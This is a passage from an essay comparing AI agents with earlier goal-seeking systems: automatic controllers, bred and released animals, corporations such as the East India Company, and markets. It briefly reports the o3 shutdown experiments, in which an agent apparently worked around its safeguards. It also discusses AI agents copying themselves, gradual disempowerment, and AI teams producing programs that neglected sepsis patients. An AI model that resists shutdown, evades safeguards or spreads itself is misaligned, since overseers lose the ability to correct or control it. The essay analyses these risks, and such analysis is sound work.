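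The biggest difference is that a controller has no model of the people in charge. The computers on Flight 72 overrode the captain for a few seconds, but they weren't trying to keep him from regaining control. His stick worked normally once the false reading had passed. An AI agent can have such a model, and the o3 shutdown experiments suggest that an agent may sometimes act on it. Interlocks and trips are reliable partly because an ordinary controller can't look for a way around them. Engineers would have to protect an AI agent's safeguards from the agent itself.

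Delay is a problem for both automatic controllers and AI agents. People who review an AI agent's work and correct it are part of a feedback loop, and a daily review comes too late if the agent's mistakes build up within minutes. The time available can be even shorter when automated systems also react to one another, as in the 2010 flash crash. The equation for a delayed controller is far too simple to give a safe interval for reviewing AI agents, but it suggests that faster agents need faster supervision or tighter limits on what they can change between reviews.

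Safety engineers have been cautious about AI. According to Lundteigen, the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI in safety functions. She explains that training data specifies an AI system's behaviour only implicitly, that engineers can't review its code in the usual way, and that its behaviour is hard to predict. Engineers raised similar worries in the 1980s about replacing relays with programmable controllers, whose software was harder to verify and could hide faults for years. They accepted these controllers after developing stricter methods for writing and checking the software. A draft revision from BSI, the British standards body, would cover two classes of AI software, one of them only with additional requirements from a separate specification. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

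## Domesticated animals and biological control agents

Working animals decide for themselves where to go and what to do next, whereas a steam engine's governor can only move a valve. Sheepdogs, honeybees and beetles released into an orchard all look for food and mates without anyone approving each step. They are therefore agents, and unlike steam engines they also reproduce. People have lived with such animals since wolves became dogs at least 15,000 years ago, so there is a long record of goal-directed systems acting on their own.

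Breeders domesticate an animal by changing what it wants over many generations, and they usually fence it in as well. In biological control, people leave an animal's appetites unchanged and release it where they are useful.

### Breeding foxes for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment in Novosibirsk to see whether breeding for tameness alone could turn foxes into something like dogs. He used silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox that farmers kept for fur. According to *Human Social Evolution*, most of them reacted to a gloved hand with fear, aggression or both, but a few were calmer and more curious.

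The researchers first removed the most fearful and aggressive foxes from the breeding stock, then bred from roughly the tamest tenth of each generation. They didn't train the foxes, because they wanted any change to come from breeding. Foxes in the tamest class whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. The geneticist Lyudmila Trut, who later ran the experiment, reported in 1999 that this class made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70–80% after about forty years.

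The foxes seem to have become less afraid, not just better behaved during the test. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a 2025 review, describes a comparison between ordinary Finnish farm foxes and foxes from a line selected for more than 30 generations. The selected foxes had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood before and after they were caught and restrained. The groups were small, with fewer than 20 foxes each.

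Selection can also make animals more dangerous. The same institute bred a second line of foxes for aggression, so the result depends on which temperament the breeder selects for. Selection works fastest on genetic differences already present in the population. According to *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure*, the tame line changed so much in its first ten generations that its founders probably already carried the relevant genes.

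Later researchers have disputed what the experiment proves, partly because the founders weren't wild. *Being a Dog* traces them to Canadian farm foxes already bred for docility for more than 50 generations, so ten generations is far too low an estimate for taming a wild fox. Belyaev's foxes are also famous for developing floppy ears, curly tails and white patches, supposedly as side effects of tameness. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* rejects that explanation for the traits that domestic animals share. Neither dispute much weakens the finding about behaviour, since the selected foxes became far tamer than ordinary farm foxes.

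Belyaev's team had almost complete control over its foxes. It decided which ones mated, did not let outside foxes into the breeding line and could wait decades for results. Most farmers have similar control over a dairy herd, and domestic animals are safe partly for that reason.

### When the fences fail

Feral pigs in the United States descend from domestic pigs that escaped or were released. They now roam 35 states (Boyer, Smith and Park, *Feral hogs are running wild in 35 states*, 2026). A sow can have two litters a year, with four to twelve piglets in each. Pigs make good livestock because they breed quickly and eat almost anything, but these traits also make escaped pigs very hard to get rid of.

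The US Department of Agriculture's animal and plant health service (APHIS) estimates in *Manage the Damage* that feral pigs cause at least $3.4 billion in damage a year. They dig up crops, foul streams and carry diseases that can infect livestock and people. Trapping them may only drive them onto neighbouring land, and each landowner has a reason to wait for the neighbours to pay for it. Boyer and colleagues studied a federal programme that paid landowners in ten southern states to act together. Insurance claims for wildlife damage to corn averaged about 10 acres per policy in counties with the programme and 70 acres in counties without it. They found no difference for soybeans, wheat, cotton or peanuts.

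Twelve states have eradicated their feral pigs since 2014, so an escape isn't always permanent. But a federal official told Fortune (2022), "We won't have the resources to eradicate pigs in Texas in my lifetime."

### Releasing one species against another

Pests often do so much damage because they have arrived in a new country without the predators and parasites that fed on them at home. In classical biological control, researchers collect one of these natural enemies from the pest's native region and release it where the pest has spread. If the release works, the enemy breeds, follows the pest from field to field and keeps its numbers down for decades at no further cost. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, point out that the benefit and the risk both come from the released animals' ability to reproduce and spread by themselves.

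The best-known success began in 1888, when the cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect from Australia, was ruining California's citrus groves. The entomologist Albert Koebele went to Australia and found a ladybird, the vedalia beetle, eating the scale. His first three shipments contained 129 beetles. By the following summer, breeders in California had given growers more than 10,000. With the help of a parasitic fly, also from Australia, the beetles soon reduced the scale to the point where it was no longer a serious pest. The vedalia beetle eats little except this scale and its close relatives, so it became rare when the scale did.

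The cactus moth fed on cacti in both Australia and Florida, but it succeeded as a control agent in Australia and did harm in Florida, where some of the cacti are rare. Australia has no native cacti, and after 1926 the moth's caterpillars cleared imported prickly pear from millions of hectares there. In 1957 officials released the moth on Caribbean islands to control native prickly pears that farmers regarded as weeds. It later reached Florida, either by itself or on nursery plants, and now threatens a critically endangered cactus there.

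### The cane toad

In June 1935 Reginald Mungomery, who worked for Queensland's sugar industry researchers, collected 102 cane toads in Hawaii, hoping they would eat the beetles damaging the state's sugar cane. PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia* records that all but one survived the voyage. They bred so quickly that on 19 August, less than two months after they landed, he and his colleagues released 2,400 toads around the town of Gordonvale.

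The toads failed to control the beetles. The National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads* quotes the entomologist Walter Froggatt, who warned in 1936 that the toad "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". Females lay up to 30,000 eggs at a time, and the toad's poison kills many of the animals that try to eat it. Cane toads now occupy more than 500,000 square kilometres and are moving west at 40–60 kilometres a year, according to Australian Geographic's *Defining Moments in Australian History*. The Australian government doubts that anyone will ever find a way to control them across the whole country.

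### The rosy wolfsnail

Officials took the rosy wolfsnail, a predatory snail from the southern United States, to many Pacific islands to attack the giant African snail, a crop pest. Gerlach, Barker and colleagues reviewed the results in *Negative impacts of invasive predators used as biological control agents* (2020). Hawaii's Board of Agriculture and Forestry released 616 wolfsnails on Oahu in 1955. Within three years, collectors had gathered 12,000 from the release sites and sent them to the rest of Oahu, other Hawaiian islands and elsewhere.

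The wolfsnail was introduced to Tahiti in 1974 and to neighbouring Moorea in 1977. These islands had dozens of species of small tree snail that lived nowhere else, and biologists had studied their evolution for almost a century. The wolfsnail ate the tree snails, and by 1987 Moorea had lost nearly all of them. *From 61 species to five* (Coote and Loève, 2003) counted 56 of the Society Islands' 61 species as extinct in the wild, though some of these survived in zoos. It adds that officials had gone ahead with the introduction against expert advice. On the island of Huahine, many women who made jewellery from the shells lost their livelihoods.

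The evidence that the wolfsnail caused the decline of the islands' tree snails is unusually good. Gerlach and colleagues found no sign that they were declining before it arrived, and on Raiatea the one species that survived lived higher up the mountains than wolfsnails could permanently settle. There is no good evidence that the wolfsnail ever controlled the giant African snail, whose numbers on three of the islands had begun to fall before the wolfsnail arrived. Somebody still released wolfsnails on the island of Futuna in 1993, despite a ban.

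The wolfsnail now seems to have died out on several of the Society Islands, but too late to save the tree snails. Removing a released animal therefore doesn't necessarily undo the harm it did.

### How often releases go wrong

Biological control agents usually have little effect after release. *An Alternative Perspective for the Theory of Biological Control* reports that 74% of the 2,384 natural enemy species used against insects and similar pests achieved no control, as did 62% of those used against weeds. Many never established a lasting population, so they neither controlled the pest nor caused harm.

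Biological control agents have rarely caused serious recorded harm. *Predicting natural enemy efficacy in biological control using ex-ante analyses* counts 283 invasive insects and weeds that were partially or completely controlled, and only ten cases with bad outcomes. But the ten cases include only well-documented effects on native species, and they exclude the cactus moth in Florida because nobody deliberately released it there.

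Suckling and Sforza looked at 512 species released against weeds. They found that 91.6% had no known effect on other plants and 7.6% had only minor effects. The remaining 0.8%, four insects, reduced populations of other plants. Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019), in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, counted any attack, however brief, on a plant that people valued, and got a higher figure of 13.1% (60 of 457 species).

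A newer survey of 1,099 natural enemies tested or used in Latin America and the Caribbean, Van Lenteren and Bueno's *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents* (2026), found serious harm from only three introduced species: the harlequin ladybird, the cane toad and the Indian mongoose. But more than half of the 1,099 were native to the region, and many of the others never established. By their figures, about 200 foreign insects and other invertebrates did establish, and only the ladybird did serious harm, a rate of about 0.5%. Both foreign vertebrates on the list, the toad and the mongoose, did serious harm.

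These rates are probably too low, because people rarely checked for side effects until about fifty years ago. They would probably have noticed large declines, at least among plants, but nobody would have noticed a small decline in an obscure native wasp. Even a low failure rate can also mean a lot of damage. Gerlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the rosy wolfsnail, which counts as a single failure in such lists, caused 134 land snail extinctions.

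### Testing appetites before release

Researchers can reduce the risk by finding out what an animal will eat before they release it. This is called host-range testing, and for an insect meant to attack a weed it works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers list the weed's closest relatives, then more distant ones, along with crops and native plants that matter locally.
2. They put the insect on each plant in quarantine and record whether it feeds, lays eggs and produces young that survive.
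3. They compare the results with what the insect eats in its native region.
4. Regulators decide whether to allow the release.

The order of the list matters because plant-eating insects that accept a new plant usually choose a relative of their original host. Before releasing a weevil against the weed parthenium, researchers tested it on 68 other plant species in Australia, 38 in South Africa and 31 in Ethiopia, according to *The Host Range and Risk Assessment of the Stem-Boring Weevil, Listronotus setosipennis*.

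Hinz and colleagues divide the history of these tests into three periods. Until 1960, researchers either did no testing or checked only that the insect would not attack crops. From 1961 to 1990, they tested more relatives of the weed, but mostly species from the insect's native region. After about 1990, they increasingly included native plants from the country where they planned to release the insect.

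The share of released species that attacked plants other than their targets fell from 18.2% in the first period to 9.9% in the third. That drop could just about be due to chance, but the fall in the share of individual releases that led to an attack, from 14.8% to 5.3%, almost certainly isn't. The worst kind of attack, in which the insect lives permanently on another plant, fell from 12% of species to 1%. The recent figures are biased downward because newer releases have had less time to cause harm, but the older figures are also too low because early researchers seldom looked for it.

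The tests themselves were very accurate. Hinz and colleagues found 62 cases in which an insect unexpectedly attacked a plant. In 58 of them, nobody had tested that plant. The tests failed in only four cases, where researchers had tested the plant and judged it safe, and none of the four did significant harm.

Tests can only reveal harm to things that the testers think to include. In the 1960s, researchers checked that a European weevil was safe for crops before releasing it to control thistles in North America. They tested it on only one native thistle because few people then cared about native thistles. The weevil now attacks many of them, including rare species.

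Testing can also lead regulators to reject a safe species, because caged insects often accept plants that they would ignore outdoors. In *Successes We May Not Have Had*, Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues examined five insects that controlled weeds in the United States and concluded that regulators would probably not approve any of them today.

### Where the safety came from

All these animals had goals and acted without supervision, and most did no large recorded harm. Like the record of automatic controllers, this is evidence against the strong form of the objection. The vedalia beetle pursued its food as persistently as the rosy wolfsnail did, but it was much safer because it ate so few things. Later insects were safer because researchers tested what they would eat before releasing them.

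It is harder to get the same protection for AI agents. Companies mostly want general-purpose agents, which are more like the toad than the beetle. An insect's appetite is also largely inherited and changes slowly, while users give an AI agent a new goal for each task. A weevil has no use for sunflowers as a means of getting more parthenium, so instrumental convergence does not apply to it. AI developers also have no equivalent of the plant family tree for predicting which untested situations are most likely to cause trouble.

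Biological control also shows the risk of relying on later correction. Van Lenteren and Bueno note that a natural enemy is difficult or impossible to eradicate once it has established. It can also spread beyond the country that approved it. Of the 457 weed-control species that Hinz and colleagues studied, 67 reached other countries by themselves or by accident, and 14 of those attacked plants other than their targets there. Screening was so important because people usually could not undo a mistaken release.

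### Spreading without a plan

None of these animals could plan better than people. A pig can learn to avoid a trap, but it can't work out what the trapper will do next year or persuade a legislature to cut the trapping budget. These animals belong in the same cell as thermostats in the two-by-two table of goals and ability, so their mostly good record is little reassurance about agents that can outmanoeuvre people.

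Their failures are more informative, because they show that an agent needs little intelligence to do lasting damage. Wolfsnails wiped out dozens of species without any plan. They needed only to reproduce, eat many kinds of prey and reach islands where the prey had no defence. Intelligence may still help an invader. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* uses records for 688 species and links birds' success in new places to their ability to invent new behaviour.

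These invasions cost billions of dollars and destroyed species, but none came close to threatening civilisation. But an organism can do far more harm just by spreading. Plague bacteria, which cannot plan, killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population between 1347 and 1351. Nobody was using the bacteria for a purpose, so the plague isn't part of technology's safety record, but it shows that an organism can kill a large share of people without outwitting them.

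Software can also spread without planning. The Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, although Microsoft had already published a fix, and it was still on many machines years later. An AI agent that copied itself could spread far faster than toads, which have to wait for a breeding season. But a large AI model needs powerful computers and a lot of electricity, while a toad can live in any warm, damp place with insects. The agent's copies could spread only to computers they could rent, steal or persuade people to provide.

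## Corporations, bureaucracies and markets as artificial goal-seekers

A corporation, unlike a cane toad, can lobby a government that wants to get rid of it. Corporations also plan years ahead, and some have outlived all their founders. People made them on purpose and gave them aims, so they are probably the closest historical example of artificial agents that can outmanoeuvre people. How far their record applies to AI depends on whose goals they pursue and how much of their safety came from the people inside them.

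### Decisions that no member supports

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that when people say Microsoft intends to increase its profits, they are often describing more than its managers' intentions. List counts something as an agent if it has beliefs about how the world is, goals for how the world should be, and the ability to act on both. Economists explain a firm's prices by treating the firm as one agent that maximises profit, and would find it much harder to explain them from the separate wishes of its employees. List concludes that if we can't explain something's behaviour without describing it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. The pedestrians on a street fail this test because treating them as a single agent explains nothing.

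A group's decisions can also differ from what most of its members think. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, gives the example of three judges who must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge finds that the evidence was inadmissible, another that the confession was forced, and the third finds neither. Two judges favour a retrial. But if the court votes on each reason separately, both reasons lose by two votes to one, and the court refuses the retrial.

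In extreme cases, a group can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. Suppose a company's rules allow it to build a factory only if demand is strong, a loan is cheap and the site is safe:

| | Strong demand? | Cheap loan? | Safe site? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Director A** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Director B** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Director C** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority on each question** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

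If the board votes question by question, the company builds a factory that all three directors oppose. Some philosophers object that real directors would foresee this and vote tactically, so we should explain the outcome by the directors' goals rather than the company's. That is plausible for a board of three but less so for a large company, where most employees see only a small part of any decision.

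Most corporate goals arise through ordinary budgets, bonuses and promotions. A cashier wants wages and an engineer wants interesting work, but these incentives direct both of them towards profit. If profits fall, the company cuts costs or replaces its managers. A tax office likewise collects revenue whether or not its clerks approve of the tax. List describes such groups as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware instead of electronics.

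### Why a market has no goal

Markets coordinate even more people than corporations do, but nobody directs them. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a price summarises many details that no buyer or seller needs to understand, as Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) recount in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. If a tin mine floods, the price of tin rises. Food companies then use less tin and other mines dig more, though few of them know about the flood.

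This is a feedback loop, like the one in Watt's governor. But the governor holds an engine near a speed that somebody chose, while a tin market settles wherever the plans of buyers and sellers happen to match. If people stop wanting tin, the market settles somewhere else without resistance. We can explain all of this from the traders' goals, so by List's test the market itself isn't an agent.

A market can still do serious harm without anyone intending it. Farrell and colleagues give the example of carbon emissions, which prices leave out unless a government taxes them. A market also has no head office to inspect or management to replace.

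### Corporations as "slow AI"

The science fiction writer Charles Stross compared corporations to AI in *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), the published version of a keynote speech he gave in Leipzig in December 2017. Boing Boing (2017) summarised his view that corporations are "slow AIs", machines that people designed to pursue one kind of growth above any moral consideration. Stross used the history of corporations to forecast what computer AI might do.

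Another science fiction writer, Chiang, made a similar comparison that month in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, but directed it at the technology industry. Chiang argued that corporations are already machines that pursue a goal without the insight to question it. On this view, executives who fear superintelligent AI are imagining a machine that behaves like their own companies.

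Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that corporations resemble the AI people fear. Facebook, for example, consists of people who know that offline friendships matter, but the company has little incentive to act on that knowledge. He denied, however, that the resemblance makes fears about AI absurd. Stars resemble fusion power plants, and that doesn't show that engineers will never build a fusion power plant. Chiang was mainly criticising capitalism, so the reply doesn't fully address his argument, but it is a good answer to anyone who uses the comparison to dismiss AI risk.

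An optimist might find the comparison reassuring, because humanity has lived with powerful artificial agents for four centuries and survived, while a pessimist might point to the harm those agents did and how long it took to stop them.

The usual reply to both the optimist and the pessimist is that people do a corporation's thinking, at human speed. Its board may meet once a month. Its plans have to make sense to the people who carry them out, any of whom can object, resign or talk to a journalist. This is why Carlsmith set corporations apart from AI systems. The reply weakens the optimist's argument more, because an AI agent may lack the features that made corporations controllable. The pessimist can answer that if slow organisations full of people were hard to correct, fast ones without people probably won't be easier. However, developers can retrain an AI model or restore an earlier version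 of it, and neither is possible with a board of directors.

Farrell and colleagues also compare AI with markets and bureaucracies, but they deny that large models are agents at all. In their account, a language model condenses an enormous body of human writing into a usable summary, much as a price condenses facts about supply and demand. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues expect the effects of large models to differ from those of steam and electricity, and think they may be as large as those of print, which helped bring about the French Revolution.

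If they are right, the relevant safety record is that of social technologies, which is worse than electricity's. People learned to limit the damage, with libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks, but Farrell and colleagues stress that this took sustained effort. Americans went through nearly a century of bank panics before Congress created federal deposit insurance in 1933.

Farrell and colleagues' description of AI models fits a question-answering chatbot much better than a model with tools and a task. They wrote in March 2025 that making models larger would not turn them into agents. Developers have since built many agents by adding software around the models. Farrell and colleagues accept that future systems might be more like agents, but treat those systems as a separate question.

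In a later newsletter essay, *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell quotes his co-author Cosma Shalizi, who wrote in 2010 that markets and bureaucracies have an implacable "drive" to expand. Shalizi avoided the word "purpose" because it made them sound too human. List would allow that a bureaucracy can have a purpose, but on both accounts an organisation can grow in a direction few of its members chose.

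### The East India Company

The English East India Company is a good example. On 31 December 1600, Elizabeth I granted a group of London merchants a fifteen-year monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. The merchants wanted pepper and other spices. For a century and a half the Company mostly traded from coastal settlements. A charter of 1661 allowed it to make war on non-Christian rulers, but when it fought the Mughal Empire in the 1680s, it lost and paid a fine.

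The Mughal Empire broke up during the eighteenth century, and the Company hired Indian soldiers to fight French rivals and local rulers. In June 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 Company troops against the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. Clive had secretly arranged for one of the ruler's generals to betray him, and afterwards put that general on the throne. In 1765, after another Company victory, the emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, where 20 to 30 million people lived. The Company could now use those taxes to buy Indian cloth. By 1803 it had an army of about 200,000 men, most of them Indian.

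The East India Company's directors in London had not planned its conquests. They often opposed wars because of the cost, but a letter took about six months to reach India, and officers there could make fortunes from conquest. The result looks like instrumental convergence, since an organisation with a commercial goal acquired an army and territory as a means of making money. The officers' personal greed also explains much of it.

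Poor harvests and a failed monsoon led to famine in Bengal in 1769 and 1770. The East India Company cancelled less than 5% of the land tax that year and added 10% for the next. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, estimated that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. Later writers converted his estimate to ten million deaths, while some modern historians put the number between one and two million. Hastings also reported that tax collections were higher in 1771 than before the famine, because officials had kept them up by force. Critics accused some Company employees of profiting from the rice trade.

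Parliament acted mainly because of money. In 1772 the Company could not pay its debts and asked the government for a loan. It got £1.4 million, along with the first of several laws that reduced its independence:

| Year | What Parliament did | Years since the Company gained the right to tax Bengal |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Put Bengal under a governor-general and council, and provided for a supreme court in Calcutta | 8 |
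| 1784 | Gave a government board control over the Company's political and military decisions | 19 |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly of trade with India | 48 |
| 1833 | Ended its remaining trade | 68 |
| 1858 | Transferred its rule to the Crown | 93 |

The 1784 law also declared that conquest in India was against the nation's wishes, yet the Company went on to conquer most of the country. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled. British forces crushed the rebellion with great loss of life, and Parliament ended the Company's rule the following year.

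Parliament was slow to correct the Company, partly because many members owned shares in it and the Company agreed in 1767 to pay the government £400,000 a year. Parliament had the most influence when the Company needed something, such as a loan or the renewal of its charter.

The East India Company was safe only in the narrow sense that it did not cause a civilisation-wide catastrophe. That standard does not count the Bengalis who died, or the millions of people who lived for decades under a company they could not vote out. The people it harmed most had no seats in Parliament. The correction of 1858 only replaced the Company's rule with rule by the British government. India became independent in 1947, 182 years after the Company gained the right to tax Bengal.

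### Why company law works on people

The East India Company's charter was a useful means of control because it expired. From 1793 Parliament renewed the Company's privileges for twenty years at a time, and it used the 1813 and 1833 renewals to end the Company's trade. Most modern companies can exist indefinitely, but many need licences that a regulator can withdraw.

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it does. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List calls this a responsibility gap and would close it by also holding the company itself responsible, for example by taking some of its assets or its permission to operate.

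Bankruptcy stops a company from pursuing a losing plan indefinitely, because creditors can take control of its assets. Antitrust law limits how much of a market one company can control, but it can be slow. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890, and the Supreme Court did not order the break-up of the oil company Standard Oil until 1911.

All these methods work largely because companies consist of people. Fines hurt shareholders, who can replace the managers, and managers fear prison. When a court orders a company to split up, its employees generally obey even if their boss doesn't want them to. Clerks can also hand over documents that their managers want to hide.

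An AI agent has no savings to lose and can't go to prison, and other copies may keep running after someone shuts one down. Courts can still punish the people who own or operate it, which may be enough while those people can control it. List points out that AI systems don't need human participation as group agents do, so some responsibility for their actions may belong to no human. List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if developers had built them to reason morally or someone had accepted liability. Regulators could check the second condition much more easily.

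### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove a deeper safeguard, the dependence of firms and states on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. Companies serve human wants partly because people have money, and most people have it because they can do useful work.

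States depend on people too. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they need most citizens to obey the law without being constantly forced to. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them.

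The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems become cheaper and better than people at most work, including management and government.
2. Firms and states that keep people in these jobs fall behind competitors that don't.
3. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits, and on automated police and soldiers who don't refuse orders.
4. Firms and states lose many of their reasons to serve people, and people lose the means to make them.
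5. Attempts to fix one institution put more strain on another. If a government supports everyone from AI profits, for example, people depend on the state just when it has stopped depending on them.

In the worst case, people could no longer secure even food and land. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying anyone, because each one could be doing exactly what a firm or government asked. The argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems have goals of their own. It also suggests another reason past technologies were safe. Steam engines and computers changed people's jobs but left firms and states dependent on human workers.

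The East India Company needed the labour and taxes of Bengal's farmers but still taxed them through a famine, so being needed is weak protection for people with no political power. But the Company also needed Indian soldiers, who could rebel, as an army of obedient machines would not, and their rebellion led to the end of its rule.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such scenarios leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that make the problem worse but, on Jedlička's reading, none that hold it back. In the past, people who expected a technology to harm them have organised against it, and Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could provoke major social conflict. This is a fair criticism of scenarios in which society slides into disaster with little opposition, but resistance has to come while people still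 have some leverage, such as the ability to strike. Jedlička doesn't promise a safe outcome either, since the conflict itself could be very destructive.

Other critics think the people who run institutions would protect their own power. Shareholders don't want to lose control of their companies, and with trustworthy AI advisers they could ask whether a proposed change would disempower them. They add that keeping people alive would cost very little in an economy that AI had made enormously rich. Defenders of the argument answer that an organisation that spends time or money keeping humans in charge will lose to one that doesn't.

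Much depends on whether keeping humans in charge has a one-off cost or a continuing one. In an invented example, two equally large companies compete, and only one keeps humans in charge. If this costs it a fifth of its resources once, and both then grow at the same rate, it will always have about 44% of their combined resources. If instead it grows by 18% a year while its rival grows by 20%, its share will fall to 46% after ten years and 16% after a century. Nobody knows which case is more realistic, but governments can also limit competition from reckless companies by law.

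Even if these critics are right, they show only that some humans would stay in control. A few shareholders and officials could keep their power while everyone else lost theirs, much as the East India Company's investors made money while people in Bengal starved.

The comparison with oil states is suggestive but not decisive. Norway was a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Institutions that people build while they still have influence may therefore last after the state needs those people less. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, police and army, so its record doesn't show what happens when a state barely needs people.

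### Organisations made of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides some early experimental evidence about organisations without people in them. It compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model, using five models from Anthropic. In the main experiments, a team had one project manager and eight programmers, and the programmers could not message one another.

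One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so a program that stayed within the budget could treat only 14 patients, and the agents had to choose between the safety target and the budget.

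Teams mostly chose worse than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was on average 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaves alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a team on another task.

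Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had another AI model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, but adjusting for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. This doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, since an agent that gave less weight to patients' welfare might both skip the tests and choose a cheaper program. The link was also weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

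Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. A similar remedy worked when teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical projects such as evading sanctions. In that setting, though, the researchers found a clear gap mainly with an older model, Opus 4.1.

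The experiments covered only one company's models, and the researchers chose tasks on which earlier work had already found a gap. Even so, the results give some support to the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that making each AI system behave well is not enough. No agent had to have patients' deaths as a goal for the team to produce something that a single agent would often have rejected. Each could concentrate on its own part of the program, as its developers had trained it to do.

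Human organisations appoint safety officers for much the same reason, so some lessons from running companies seem to apply to AI teams. But the remedy worked because the agent in charge of safety used its authority to protect patients. An agent with other goals would have had the same permission to change every file.

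## Whether agency is a choice made at deployment

In the experiments with AI teams, somebody had to give the agent in charge of safety permission to change every file. Narayanan and Kapoor's first reply to the objection about goals is that people make decisions like this whenever they deploy AI. In their 2025 guide, they say that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. A model that isn't connected to anything can't move money or delete records. Before it can do either, one company has to build a product around it, another has to buy the product, and a manager has to decide which accounts it may use. Each of them can refuse or limit what the model is allowed to do.

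They expect most organisations to be careful out of self-interest, because a poorly controlled agent makes too many expensive mistakes. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they admit that letting AI handle larger tasks from start to finish will be an "ever-present temptation", but they expect the risk of accidents to discourage people from going too far, and they want regulators to add pressure.

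This doesn't require a person to approve every action. The essay describes that as an extreme kind of oversight, under which either the person approves actions without really checking them or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. It argues for intermediate controls, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires, stopping it automatically at set limits, and making its actions reversible. For example, a system that books business trips might search freely but buy only refundable tickets costing no more than £300 each, and stop if it has booked more than five in an hour.

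If the reply is right, AI differs less from electricity than it seems to. AI would be a tool that people turn into an agent each time they deploy it as one, and they could stop doing so.

### Three plans for AI that doesn't act

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of this argument in a 2012 critique of a research group that worried about superintelligent AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the argument. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate calculating from acting, so they can build a "tool AI" that doesn't act.

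Some people objected that even a tool has to act to collect data. Karnofsky answered that the tool could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more. He accepted that people racing for power might build agents anyway, but thought this called for security measures against reckless builders.

A tool is less safe if its user can't judge its advice. One early reader imagined a tool that finds a plan for peace on earth and invites the user to press Enter. The user does, and two years later only crickets are left. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the AI is one of its owner's most useful resources, so the best plan for many goals would use it. A tool could therefore give honest advice and still keep recommending that its owner let it act.

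Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected advanced AI to consist of many separate services, such as translating, designing and planning. Together they could do anything a general agent could, including developing new services. Engineers could test each service separately and have rival systems check one another. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex compares this with physical technology. The human body can run, lift and fight, but engineers built separate machines for these tasks, such as cars, cranes and guns.

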